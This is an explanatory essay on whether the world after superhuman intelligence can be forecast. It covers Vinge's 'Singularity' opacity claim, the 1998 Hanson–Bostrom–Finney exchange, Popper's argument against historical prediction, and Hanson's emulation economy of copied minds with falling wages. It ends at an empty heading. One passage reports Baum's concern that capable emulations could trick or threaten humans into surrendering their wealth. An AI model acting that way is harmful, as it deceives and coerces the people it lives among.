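# Forecasting the world after superhuman intelligence from economics, physics and convergent goals

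## The claim that prediction fails beyond superhuman intelligence

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. The opacity claim is that people living before superhuman intelligence cannot predict the world after it. Its best-known source is Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer and mathematician at San Diego State University, who popularised the name "the Singularity" for the transition to superhuman intelligence.

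Others have tried to forecast the world after superhuman intelligence. The economist Robin Hanson worked out wages and population for an economy of copied human minds. Economists have extended growth models to the case where machines do all the work, and physicists have calculated upper limits on computation and energy. Researchers have also argued that capable agents with very different aims would want many of the same means, and have modeled how fast a civilization could spread between the stars. People have meant several different things by the claim that prediction fails beyond superhuman intelligence, and whether any of this work refutes it depends on which meaning is used.

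### What Vinge wrote

Vinge first published the idea in an opinion piece for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, according to his own *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. He wrote that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole" (quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry). He thought some science-fiction writers had already run into this problem, because they could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future.

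The argument came ten years later, in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. Vinge argued that animals often adapt to problems no faster than natural selection works, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster by running through possibilities in their heads. Machines that ran such simulations much faster still would open a gap like the one between humans and the lower animals, and they could use some of that speed to build even better machines. At that point, he wrote, "our old models must be discarded". He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

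This supports the claim of rapid change much better than the claim of unpredictability. Vinge had "only analogies to point to", chiefly the rise of humankind, for what would happen a month or two after the event.

Vinge also distinguished two ways a mind could exceed a human one. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-equivalent mind running very fast. "Strong superhumanity" is a better kind of mind. A dog's mind, for example, might run at high speed for a thousand subjective years without reaching one human insight. Vinge thought the real strangeness lay in the strong kind, but he still made predictions about it. Such minds would communicate at bandwidths far above speech, copy and merge pieces of themselves, and grow or shrink to fit the problem. Their world would still have niches for automation of about human ability. In 1998 Vinge admitted that someone who believed nothing could be known would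 have no grounds for making these predictions.

Many people now describe the idea with another image taken from black holes, the event horizon, which is the boundary beyond which no light can escape. The phrase appears neither in the 1983 passage nor in the 1993 paper, where Vinge wrote of "an opaque wall across the future". Stewart Brand used it in his introduction to a revised version of the paper, Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), which appeared in the December 1993 issue of the *Whole Earth Review* that Brand guest-edited. In Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), a set of emails, Michael Lorrey wrote of the "singularity event horizon", and Vinge answered that he preferred "singularity" to "horizon". A horizon sounded to him like the technical horizons of the past, which human minds had been flexible enough to cope with. It also suggested that the same person would come out on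 the other side, and he compared the change to an embryo becoming a child.

Vinge liked the word "singularity" for its meaning in mathematical modelling, which is more modest than the black hole suggests. He explained that a singularity in a model is a place where a smooth, simple description fails and a more complicated one becomes necessary. In this sense, nothing has to become infinite, and another model could work where the old one fails.

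### The event-horizon school

Yudkowsky (2007), a theorist of artificial intelligence, sorted views of the Singularity into three schools, each with a core claim and a strong claim. The accelerating change school holds that new technology speeds up the development of more technology. Its strong claim is that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when future inventions will arrive. The intelligence explosion school holds that smarter minds can make minds that are smarter still. Its strong claim is that each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, until superintelligence exists.

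Vinge represents the remaining school, the event horizon. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, so technology that improves on those brains will make the future different in kind and weirder than most science fiction. The strong claim adds that the future after smarter-than-human minds is "absolutely unpredictable", because only a mind at least as smart as a superhuman intelligence could work out what that intelligence would do. The school compares this to the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves nobody can predict without playing at its level.

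Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. For example, anyone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099 is trying to outguess superhuman minds and assuming that those minds would not speed up progress.

An onlooker who cannot predict Deep Blue's next move can still expect it to win, and can be certain that its bishops will move diagonally. The chess example therefore shows that individual moves are unpredictable, but it does not support the strong claim that everything is.

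Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings of the term. One is a "prediction horizon", which could result from either rapid change or the emergence of superhuman intelligence. Reading the record afterwards could in principle help someone who lost track of events because they moved too fast, but not someone who cannot follow the thinking at all. A society of ordinary human minds running a thousand times too fast for anyone to watch would be hard to follow only because of its speed.

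### The exchange of 1998

The most sustained early criticism appeared in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998). Hanson invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and an open email discussion ran from 6 to 20 September. Vinge noted that the most frequent complaint was about unknowability, rather than the usual objection that machines would never equal human minds.

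The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three things that Vinge had combined: extremely fast progress, the arrival of superintelligence, and unpredictability. The first two could happen and people could still predict the result. Bostrom called unpredictability a very strong claim because it means that knowledge of the later world is unobtainable, not just that people have little of it now. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to steer the transition, because they could not tell which present actions would lead to which results.

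That consequence does not make the claim false, but it makes the claim hard to follow in practice, and Vinge did not follow it. In 1993 he compared the coming change to an avalanche and argued that people could still set the initial conditions, so that things went in "ways that are less inimical than others". He doubted that anyone would know the right nudge, but he did not say that all nudges were equally good.

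Bostrom then predicted that a superintelligence would start a wave of colonization, spreading through space as a sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. This put him at odds with Vinge on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens in such a large, old universe. Vinge had suggested that advanced civilizations might be too weird to interact with, but an expanding sphere would be hard to miss even if its makers were weird. Bostrom also expected that if several independent agents competed, we could predict some of their behaviour from economic rationality, though he suspected that there might be only one agent.

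Bostrom's most ambitious proposal was the "track hypothesis". It holds that people will create the first superintelligences, or become them, and so should be able to influence what those minds value. The minds will then use advanced technology to reshape the world to suit those values, which they would not drop however intelligent they became. Bostrom thought a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into park benches was implausible only because nobody would have a reason to build one. Each value that influential people might plausibly hold at the time therefore defines an end state, the arrangement of matter that contains as much of that value as possible. On this view, the future has a small number of possible tracks, each leading to one of these end states, and once events are on a track they follow it to the end.

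The hypothesis is weakest in assuming that the creators control the superintelligence's values. Bostrom allowed that a serious mistake could produce a superintelligence with values nobody intended. The list of tracks would then become very long, because a survey of what influential people want would no longer narrow it. The hypothesis also requires one value to prevail, since a world divided among several values has no single maximum to settle into. Knowing which value prevailed would still leave much unknown. For example, someone told that the future will contain the greatest possible amount of pleasure would not know what physical structure achieves that, or what the pleasure feels like.

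Hanson disputed the comparison on which Vinge's case mostly depends, that posthumans would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. He denied that creatures can be ranked so that each is incomprehensible to those below it. Goldfish don't understand humans because they have no abstract understanding of anything. Humans have general language and a developed science of minds, and groups of humans already understand systems that no member could understand alone. Hanson expected prediction to become gradually harder the further ahead people look, as it always has.

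Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against this. He wrote that his intuition still favoured the strong version of unknowability, but that a view closer to Hanson's had become increasingly plausible to him over the previous five or ten years. He imagined a superhuman whose conscious part was no deeper than a person's but was supported by an enormous unconscious apparatus, something like a human with extraordinarily good intuition.

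Hal Finney, a software developer, disputed the common inference that humans will understand nothing about posthumans because a posthuman will be to a human as a human is to an insect. Insects do not understand anything in the human sense, so he based the comparison on what they do have, a working model of their surroundings built into them by evolution. A butterfly finds flowers and avoids large animals, including humans. Since some humans do try to catch butterflies, its model is accurate about the one aspect of human behaviour it covers. Lice, fleas and roaches have lived off humanity for ages without understanding human nature. Finney argued that people might likewise predict those aspects of superhuman behaviour that they can describe at their own level, while missing nearly all the thought behind it.

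The argument separates prediction from understanding, which Vinge's 1983 wording had blurred, but it is less reassuring than it looks. Natural selection made butterflies cautious by killing careless ones over a very long history of encounters with large animals, and humans have no such history with superintelligences. The butterfly's model also does not help it anticipate a pesticide.

By 16 September Vinge had reduced his position to two points: superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for a few more years, and its existence would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Hanson replied "O.K. Uncle". He had been trying to pin down a specific theory, but as far as he could tell, Vinge meant only that superhuman minds would bring big changes. That was a little unfair, since "qualitatively less understandable" does describe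 those changes. But the phrase is a comparison with the past, so it makes the difficulty of prediction a matter of degree, which the image of a wall did not. In the message restating his position, Vinge also ranked possible futures by likelihood. He put a very sudden takeoff in widely distributed computer systems first, and second a future with no Singularity because people never learn to manage complex software.

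### Popper's argument

The best general argument that the future is unpredictable is older and does not depend on superhuman minds. The philosopher Karl Popper made it in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), against thinkers who believed they had found laws governing the course of history. He argued that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. He concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history.

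The argument depends mainly on its middle step, which rests on the logical point that predicting the content of a discovery means making it. A forecaster who stated the theory of relativity as a forecast in 1900 would have discovered relativity that year. Popper argued that this holds for any scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, and for whole societies of predictors.

The argument gets stronger when applied to superintelligence. The logic is the same whoever makes the discovery, and if minds far better than human ones do the research, discoveries that nobody can now state will shape a larger share of events.

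But Popper himself limited the argument. It allows social predictions of the form "under these conditions, this will happen", which he expected economists to use to test their theories. It rules out historical forecasts only to the extent that new knowledge affects the outcome, so it does not apply to results that would be the same whatever anyone discovered.

The claim also fails to distinguish the content of a discovery from the capability it brings. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, proposes a "Technological Completion Conjecture" that if scientific and technological effort does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Forecasters can identify some of those capabilities early by working out from established physics what a machine could do, even when nobody can yet build it. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky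 published the equation for a rocket's final speed in 1903, more than fifty years before anything reached orbit, although he could not have designed the engines that made it possible. Bostrom acknowledges that the conjecture could be wrong, because some capability might stay out of reach however long people tried. Even if it is right, people may not use every capability they obtain.

### Four versions of the claim

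Vinge, his critics and Popper were arguing about at least four different propositions.

1. Total opacity: nobody can know anything in advance about the world after superhuman intelligence.
2. Opacity of inventions and acts: nobody can say which particular things superintelligences will invent or do.
3. Opacity of values and experience: nobody can say what such minds will care about, or what it is like to be one.
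4. Opacity of detail and timing: forecasters may get the outline right, but not the particulars or the dates.

Total opacity is the strongest version of the claim and the easiest to refute. Bostrom points out that predictability is a matter of degree, and that ruling out even one scenario counts as some predictability. A single well-founded limit on what any superintelligence could do would therefore refute this version. Popper's argument supports the opacity of inventions, and the chess example supports the opacity of acts. Opacity of inventions and acts is compatible with knowing a great deal about results.

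If creators control what their machines value, it may be possible to forecast those values but not what the machines experience. The details and timing of the future are probably impossible to predict, but so are those of the next general election, and nobody considers elections wholly unpredictable. The further future can also be easier to predict than the near future. In Bostrom's example, nobody knows where a traveller will be an hour into a journey, but everyone knows she will be at her destination after five hours.

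Vinge's final wording fits none of the four exactly, because it concerns understanding rather than prediction. People can predict something without understanding it, as Finney's insects do. Understanding something also doesn't always make it predictable. Meteorologists know well how a thunderstorm works, but they cannot say whether there will be one over Vienna in six weeks.

### Conditional forecasts, and one agent or many

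Most serious attempts to forecast the world after superhuman intelligence are conditional forecasts, which predict what follows if stated assumptions hold, without claiming that they will. A conditional forecast can fail because its reasoning is bad, so the result does not follow from the assumptions. It can also fail because the assumptions are false, in which case the forecast has not been refuted but does not apply. Critics can examine the reasoning, and often some of the assumptions, before a superintelligence exists.

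A forecast becomes less certain as it relies on more assumptions. If it rests on five independent assumptions, each with an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Even a perfectly reasoned forecast may therefore describe a world that will probably not exist. The 33 per cent is the probability that this particular argument applies. The predicted result could be more likely than that, because it could also come about by some other route.

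The number of agents assumed to hold power changes the character of a forecast more than any other assumption. A singleton is a single decision-maker that no rival can constrain. It could waste half its resources without penalty, so predicting how it will use them requires knowing its final goals, the things it wants for their own sake. Bostrom's track hypothesis is a forecast of this kind, and is only as good as the guess about values it rests on. When many agents compete, those that waste resources lose ground to the rest. A forecaster can then reason from competitive pressure, and may learn something about wages or growth while knowing very little about what any agent wants. Physical law constrains the agents in both cases.

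Competition could end if one agent wins or several agree to stop competing. Forecasts that depend on competition would then no longer apply. The 1998 exchange did not settle whether competition would last. Bostrom leaned towards a single agent, while Hanson assumed competition in his economy of copied minds.

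## Wages and population in an economy of copied minds

Hanson's economy of copied minds is the most detailed forecast based on competition. Its workers are emulations, or ems, which are computer models of particular human brains that think and act as those people would. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) asked what would happen to wages if people learned to make such models, which he then called uploads, before they could write software as intelligent as a person. He extended the answer to a whole society in *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016). In both works, ems multiply until most earn about a subsistence wage, which just covers the cost of keeping a human worker alive or an em running.

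### The scenario and its assumptions

Hanson started from the possibility that intelligence is one of the hardest things anyone will ever try to design. In that case, computers could match the brain's processing power long before programmers knew how to make them think. Meanwhile, neuroscientists might learn how small units of the brain, such as cells or synapses, respond to their inputs, while knowing little about how the whole brain works. Engineers could then scan a brain, record every unit and connection, and simulate it on a computer. Hanson compared this to moving a program to a new type of machine, which requires knowing the programming language but not how the program works.

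Hanson's wage forecast depends on four assumptions: the hardware for one emulated mind, or em, costs much less than a human worker earns; engineers can copy an em and change its speed but can hardly redesign it; markets are competitive; and governments do little to restrict copying. He chose these assumptions partly because he thought them likely and partly because they keep the analysis simple.

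### How copying lowers the wage

Hanson's 1994 example was an emulated contract lawyer who is offered money for a copy of herself. The copy would own nothing, but it would have all her training and could start work at once. She agrees if she expects the copy to earn enough to find its life worth living. A lender can pay for the copy's hardware and take repayment out of its wages. As long as lawyers earn more than they cost to run, someone can profit from making another. Each new copy adds to the supply of lawyers, so the wage falls to the lowest level that any capable emulated lawyer will accept for her copies.

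Most lawyers might refuse such an offer, but that would not keep wages up. A few willing lawyers could fill the whole profession with copies, as long as there were enough of them to prevent collusion over wages. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once about 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs and engineers have found about 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds.

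Suppose that a million people in some trade earn $20 an hour, and that an em able to do the same work costs $0.50 an hour to run. If demand has unit elasticity, employers spend the same total on this work whatever the wage, in this case $20 million an hour. With 2 million workers the wage is $10, and with 10 million it is $2. At 40 million it reaches $0.50, and nobody gains by making another copy.

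A different elasticity would change the number of workers, but the wage would still fall to $0.50. The workforce would grow only about sixfold if the elasticity were 0.5, and 1,600-fold if it were 2. Someone who knew only the running cost could therefore forecast the wage but not the population, which also depends on what employers want done.

Wages would be slightly higher than running costs. Hanson told Gizmodo that employers would also have to cover each copy's share of the training cost, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. If training costs $100,000 and each copy works for 10,000 hours, training adds one cent an hour to the wage when 1,000 copies share the cost and $1 when only ten do, so unusual specialities would pay better.

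In a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quoted on Econlib in June 2016, Hanson argues that the most skilled ems can be as plentiful as any others, so most of today's wage premiums for being smart or healthy would disappear. Employers who now hire fewer lawyers than they would like because lawyers are expensive would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors. Speed makes little difference to this, because an em that runs a thousand times faster costs about a thousand times as much per hour, so a given task costs about the same.

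Economists call such wages Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. Caplan called the model "a colossal failure for centuries" as an account of biological humans, but thought it would apply once people could copy minds. Human workers take about two decades to raise and train, and over the last few centuries output has grown faster than population. But a factory could produce fully trained ems as fast as it could build computers.

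### Licences, cartels and taxes

The wage falls to running cost only if nobody can limit the copying. Suppose the government in the example licenses only 5 million workers. The wage settles at $4 an hour, and each licensed em earns $3.50 an hour above its costs. The em keeps that money if it holds its own licence, but it could be as poor as before if its owner holds the licence or the government auctions it.

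Suppose instead that there are no licences, one company owns every em, and the million humans keep working whatever the wage. Each copy the company adds lowers the wage its other copies earn, so it makes fewer than competing companies would. Its profit is greatest at about 5.3 million copies, where the wage is about $3.16. Hanson expected families of copies to do something similar on a smaller scale, deciding together how many copies to make so that they could recover the cost of training. Such an agreement fails once another family can do the job equally well.

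The effect of redistribution depends on what the government taxes and whom it pays. A tax of $1.50 an hour on each em raises the cost of running one to $2, so the wage stops falling at $2 and there are 10 million workers. If all of them are ems, the tax raises $15 million an hour, or $15 for each of the million humans who lost their jobs. A land tax paid out to humans would leave the wage at $0.50. A grant of $0.20 an hour to every em would not make ems better off for long, because investors would keep making copies until the wage fell to $0.30.

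Hanson preferred taxing ems to banning them, though he noted that when each copy is counted separately, such a tax takes from the poor to pay the relatively rich. He expected voters to react badly to emulation, but thought that without a world government, a ban in one country would only delay emulation until another country went ahead. In *The Age of Em* he accepts that strong global regulation of copying could prevent low wages, but objects that it would need surveillance, which is hard to manage.

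A country that licensed its own ems would also have to control imported work, because ems abroad could compete over the network. But Hanson's objection applies better to a single hidden copy than to an industry. Wages fall only if ems are copied on the scale of tens of millions, and that many ems need buildings, electricity and cooling that are hard to hide. Effective regulation therefore seems more feasible than he allows. A singleton could choose how many ems to make, and then the forecast would not apply.

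### Who receives the income

Employers in the example still pay $20 million an hour after the wage has fallen, but the ems spend nearly all of it to keep running. The money goes to the suppliers of their hardware, power, cooling and land, and to the lenders who paid for the copies. Hanson expects wages to become a larger share of world income, but this is less good for ems than it sounds, because most of an em's wage goes to renting a computer.

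A human cannot live on $0.50 an hour, so human living standards would depend on what people owned. In 1994 Hanson argued that total wealth would rise, and that humans with a broad mix of assets, including shares in firms that lend to ems, would gain more than they lost in wages and could stop working and still get richer. He advised people to diversify in advance, if possible by selling part of their future wages for shares in investment funds.

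People without assets would do much worse. Baum (2017), reviewing the book in *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, quotes Hanson's view that humans who own parts of the em economy "could retain substantial wealth" while the others are "likely to starve". Many people own little except their ability to work, so under this forecast they would be destitute unless somebody supported them.

Baum thinks that even the prediction for owners is too optimistic. He argues that if ems are much more capable than humans and want profit, they could trick or threaten humans into giving up their wealth. Hanson had answered a similar worry in 1994 by asking why short people do not kill all the tall people tonight. He argued that groups that live and trade together rarely revolt, because anyone who joined an attack on one group could be in the next group attacked. But he also wrote that violence is more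 common between groups that live apart. This weakens his comparison, because ems that think a thousand times faster than humans and mostly work with one another would be far more separate from humans than short people are from tall people. The wage calculation assumes property rights, so it cannot show that they would last.

### If AI arrives before emulation

Hanson's scenario requires emulation to come before AI that can do everything a person can. In a talk also titled *The Age of Em*, he said he had asked experienced AI researchers how far their field had come towards human ability in 20 years. They typically answered 5 to 10 per cent, and had noticed no acceleration. At that rate, the whole distance would take two to four centuries. In the book, he expected AI to be less than halfway there when ems arrived.

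Emulation is still far off. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on it. Researchers have produced complete wiring diagrams for a nematode worm and for several adult fruit flies, and were still correcting those of larval zebrafish in September 2025. Computer models of the worm reproduce some specific behaviours. But nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once while capturing every spike, and nobody knows how to infer what a neuron does from its structure alone. Hanson's method depends on that inference, because a fine enough scan destroys the brain and records only its structure.

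The cost of mapping has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the worm to about $100 for recent zebrafish work. At $100 each, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons of one human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Neurons in mammals are also harder to trace than those of a zebrafish larva.

Anyone with the files and the hardware can already copy an AI agent, because it is software. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimated in October 2026 that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents based on frontier models at once. An agent may be unable to do much of what a given employee does, so this is not a count of artificial workers. Even so, Hanson's order of arrival, with uploads before human-level AI, now looks unlikely. In 1994 he wrote that the upload era would end once human-level AI was available at a competitive cost, and that projecting beyond that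 point was particularly hard. The upload era may therefore never begin if AI comes first.

Hanson's wage argument applies whenever an employer can duplicate a trained worker, whether a scanned brain or a program, for little more than the price of hardware, even without the rest of his scenario. His earlier formal paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, treats total labour as the sum of human and machine labour, and mentions uploads as one way to get intelligent machines. Once the machines are worth building, wages in that model fall as fast as computer prices. If those prices halve every two years, a $20 wage falls to about 63 cents after ten. The exception is services that people want only from other humans, perhaps for the status of having a human servant. If people spend a constant share of their income on such services, human wages rise with total output.

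Bostrom also reached the wage result without relying on emulation. *Superintelligence 17*, a summary of a chapter of his book on superintelligence, lists his conditions: cheap substitutes for humans are introduced quickly, regulation is light, and property rights are strong. Under these conditions, human workers earn about as much as the substitute costs, and capital receives all the income.

Replacing ems with AI changes some steps in Hanson's argument. Hanson had to assume that a few people would be willing to have copies who are poor, whereas a company can build a program that works without pay. The company would also own the program and keep what it earns, while an em might own itself. The running cost of AI would be less stable. Engineers who do not understand a brain cannot simplify it, so an em continues to need about as much computation as the brain it copies, but programmers can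 make AI software more efficient. Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a machine worker that costs 50 cents an hour would a year later cost about 4 cents an hour.

### Wages when machines can do everything

Several recent papers conclude that automation raises wages. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that labour's share of US income fell from 67.8 to 58.4 per cent between 1987 and 2019, and estimates that more automation would reduce that share further while raising average wages. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), wages rise as long as AI and workers complement each other, meaning that each makes the other more productive. Output grows faster than pay, so workers' share of it falls. But in the same model, wages fall when AI is a perfect substitute for labour, as Hanson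 assumes it is. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) shows that when production also generates the data that makes machines better, complementarity between tasks can itself cause wages to stagnate in the long run.

Wages need not fall even if machines are perfect substitutes for human workers. The worked example took the running cost of $0.50 as fixed, which is reasonable for one trade that is too small to affect the price of computers. But if machines can do every job, the cost of running one depends on what else it could be producing. The economist Trammell argues in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* that if a robot can do a decently paid job with a kilowatt-hour of electricity, power stations will charge a lot for that electricity, and a human who does the same work can charge a lot too.

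Trammell's simplest equations show how much depends on the assumptions. The table applies them to one human worker, before and after adding machines that can do the work of 99 more workers. *K* is the amount of machine labour and *L* is the amount of human labour.

| Assumption | Output | Wage before | Wage after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes; doubling both inputs doubles output | *K* + *L* | 1 | 1 |
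| Machines can do everything but still work better alongside humans | (√*K* + √*L*)² | 1 | about 11 |
| Perfect substitutes; doubling both inputs less than doubles output | √(*K* + *L*) | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Wages fall as Hanson predicts only in the last case, and he does assume in his formal model that doubling all inputs yields less than double the output. Trammell describes another way wages could fall. If technology improves machines that work alone faster than it improves the tools humans use, investors move their money out of those tools, and human workers become less productive.

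Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, analyses a world in which computers can do all work and computing power grows without limit. Wages end up at or below the value of the computing power needed to replicate what a worker does. This resembles Hanson's result, except that Restrepo proves total wages never fall below their level before such AI existed. He considers a small group of workers who move to a zone without AI, where they produce as people did before and earn the old wage. In a competitive economy, no such move can raise total output, so the workers must already produce and earn at least that much outside the zone.

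The share of income going to human labour still shrinks toward zero, because human output stays bounded while computing power keeps growing. Hanson's claim that the wage share rises is compatible with this, because he includes the wages of ems, while Restrepo would count an em as computing power.

Restrepo's proof requires computing power and human skill to be the only scarce resources. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that in the long run land and energy will be scarce too. New technology can make up for this scarcity for a while, but not forever, since even 1 per cent productivity growth a year would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹ in 30,000 years. Barnett guesses a one in three chance that human wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. He did not calculate these odds from his model, which gives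 no dates.

His equation shows how scarce land could make a modest fall in wages dangerous. Suppose that landowners receive 10 per cent of income, technology does not change, and the number of workers and the stock of capital both grow 100-fold. Wages measured in general output then fall by only 37 per cent, but land rents rise 63-fold, so an hour's work buys only a hundredth as much land as before. People would have to bid against the owners of machines for the land they need to grow food.

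In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to be much better off anyway, because they will live on income from investments. The three work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate labour, so they have an interest in that conclusion. Restrepo accepts that his proof fails when land is scarce. A weaker result still holds, that the sum of wages and land rents does not fall, but this is little help to a worker who owns no land.

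## Daily life among copied minds, and the limits of detailed forecasts

Hanson's wage forecast depends on little more than cheap copying and competition. In *The Age of Em* he goes much further and describes how ems would work, marry, vote and swear. He explains in the *Introduction* that he wrote the book partly to prove wrong the view that nobody can foresee what a trend-breaking technology will do to society.

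### One standard result after another

Hanson supposes that cheap ems exist and asks what researchers in each academic field already believe about creatures in that position. He starts with physics and electrical engineering, moves to economics and business, and ends with sociology and psychology. He tries to be original only in the question he asks. He chooses between possible answers by likelihood and simplicity, as he did with his starting assumptions. Many answers become assumptions for later ones.

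In a passage on the working day that the psychiatrist Scott Alexander quotes in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, Hanson cites research in which mental fatigue cuts performance by about 0.1 per cent a minute and rest restores about 1 per cent a minute. Workers therefore need to rest for roughly a tenth of the day, with a break every hour or two. An em's employer can avoid paying for the break by copying a rested em, letting the copy work for an hour, deleting it and starting again from the rested original. Hanson calls these short-lived copies "spurs". He estimates that they cut costs by a factor of two or three, though whatever they learn is lost. He expects most ems at any moment to be spurs.

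He also expects ems to see the end of a spur as an hour they choose not to remember, rather than as a death. No psychologist has studied anyone in that position, but as with wages, a few willing people would be enough.

### How fast emulations would run

An em's running cost is roughly proportional to its speed over a wide range of speeds, because a brain's neurons all work at the same time. An engineer can therefore run an em at half speed on half as many processors, by giving each processor twice as many neurons to handle, or at double speed on twice as many processors.

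In the chapter *Scales*, Hanson estimates the top of that range by comparing neurons with circuits. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres a second, while signals on circuit boards travel at about half the speed of light, a million to 300 million times as fast. A neuron usually takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second. If a program needed 10,000 such switching cycles to compute whether a neuron fires, it would finish in 15 billionths of a second, about a million times faster than the neuron. Hanson concludes that ems could run at least a million times faster than humans before the cost began to rise faster than the speed.

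Memory limits how slowly it is worth running an em. A slower em needs less processing, but its stored state takes as much memory as before, so beyond some point slowing it further saves almost nothing. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* reports Hanson's estimate that this point lies somewhere between a millionth and a hundred-trillionth of human speed.

Hanson expects the typical em to run about a thousand times faster than a human, because of two opposing pressures. Running fast lets ems finish their careers before their jobs change. At a thousand times human speed, a career that feels a century long takes about five weeks. Hanson estimates that the economy doubles every month, so it would double little more than once in that time. But fast ems also notice delays. Suppose a conversation feels natural if a signal can go out and back within a human reaction time of a tenth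 of a second. For an em running a thousand times faster, the limit is a ten-thousandth of a second. Light covers 30 kilometres in that time, so the speakers can be at most 15 kilometres apart, which is the figure Hanson gives. At a million times human speed, they would have to be within 15 metres.

Expensive energy or cooling would lower the top speed, and so would a program that needed more sequential steps. If each neuron took 10 million cycles in sequence instead of 10,000, ems could run only about a thousand times faster than humans. The typical speed is less certain than the maximum because it also depends on economic growth. If the economy kept doubling every 15 years, as it does now, ems would have little need to rush through their careers.

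### Why a few people would supply most of the population

Copying removes most wage premiums for skill, and it also drives out workers who are even slightly less able than the best. Suppose that two translators' ems each cost 50 cents an hour to run, and that one translates 10 pages an hour and the other 9.5. Copies of the faster translator compete with one another until the price falls to 5 cents a page. At that price the slower translator earns 47.5 cents an hour, less than it costs to run, although both would find work in a human labour market.

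The other premise, from psychology, is that people differ in productivity even after training. Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan, and expects most wages to go to the thousand most productive clans. The people they were copied from would be about as exceptional as Olympic medallists, billionaires and heads of state. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* reports his view that a few hundred people, or perhaps a thousand, would provide all the variety the economy needs.

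Members of an em clan, as copies of the same person, would trust one another more than relatives do now, so clans could borrow money, accept legal liability and bargain over wages on their members' behalf. They could also advise each member using records of millions of similar lives. Hanson also predicts that ems will tend to be married, religious, conscientious and early risers, because productive people today are. That inference is weaker, since people may marry partly because they are doing well, in which case ems on subsistence wages might not marry.

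The concentration would disappear if training could bring almost anyone up to the highest standard, since millions of clans could then compete. It would also weaken if teams of near-identical minds kept making the same mistakes and employers paid extra for variety. A law limiting copies per person would spread work across more clans whatever their abilities. Hanson lists a much larger number of viable clans as one variation on his scenario.

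### Hot, crowded cities

People who work near one another tend to produce more, but traffic congestion is one of the main limits on city growth. Ems could meet in virtual reality without travelling, so Hanson expects most of them to live in a few enormous cities, or even in one. Space near the centre would be expensive, and in *Infrastructure* he describes city centres that extend high above and deep below ground, with temperatures and chemicals that might harm humans.

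This hardware has to be cooled. In *A Future Of Pipes*, Hanson (2013) predicts that from about 2035 computers will save energy by running their circuits more slowly, because the energy such circuits waste on each operation is proportional to their speed. Let *s* be the speed of a processor, *p* the cost of renting it for an hour, and *q* a price for energy and cooling. The cost of each operation is then *p*/*s* + *qs*. Running faster spreads the rent over more operations but uses more energy on each. The total is lowest when the two parts are equal, so half the budget goes to energy and cooling. Hanson infers that pipes would fill about half of a city's volume, but this step is weaker because equal spending does not imply equal space.

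Hanson argues that branching pipes could cool very large cities. A city ten times as wide, deep and tall has 1,000 times as much heat to remove, but only 100 times as much surface through which air or water can enter. With branching pipes, the share of the city's volume taken up by pipes rises by a fixed amount each time that volume doubles. If that amount were 1 per cent of the volume, a thousandfold expansion, or about ten doublings, would use up another 10 per cent. If output grew as the 1.1 power of activity, the larger city would produce about 2,000 times as much with 1,000 times the activity, which would easily make up for the space lost to pipes. The system needs a large supply of cool air or water nearby.

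Caplan objected that telecommuting has done little to enlarge cities so far, and that virtual beings would lose most of the social reasons for living near others. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson replied that virtual meetings would be nearly as good as real ones, but only at short distances, because fast ems would notice the delay. He added that perhaps 20 per cent of ems would do physical work. This is a good answer if ems are fast, but by the reaction-time calculation, ems running at human speed could converse naturally across 15,000 kilometres and would have much less reason to crowd together.

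Baum found some of the evidence strained. For one claim about the benefits of crowding, Hanson cites a press article on Amazon's data centres. Those data centres are large, but that does not show that em cities would be large too.

### How much detail the method can carry

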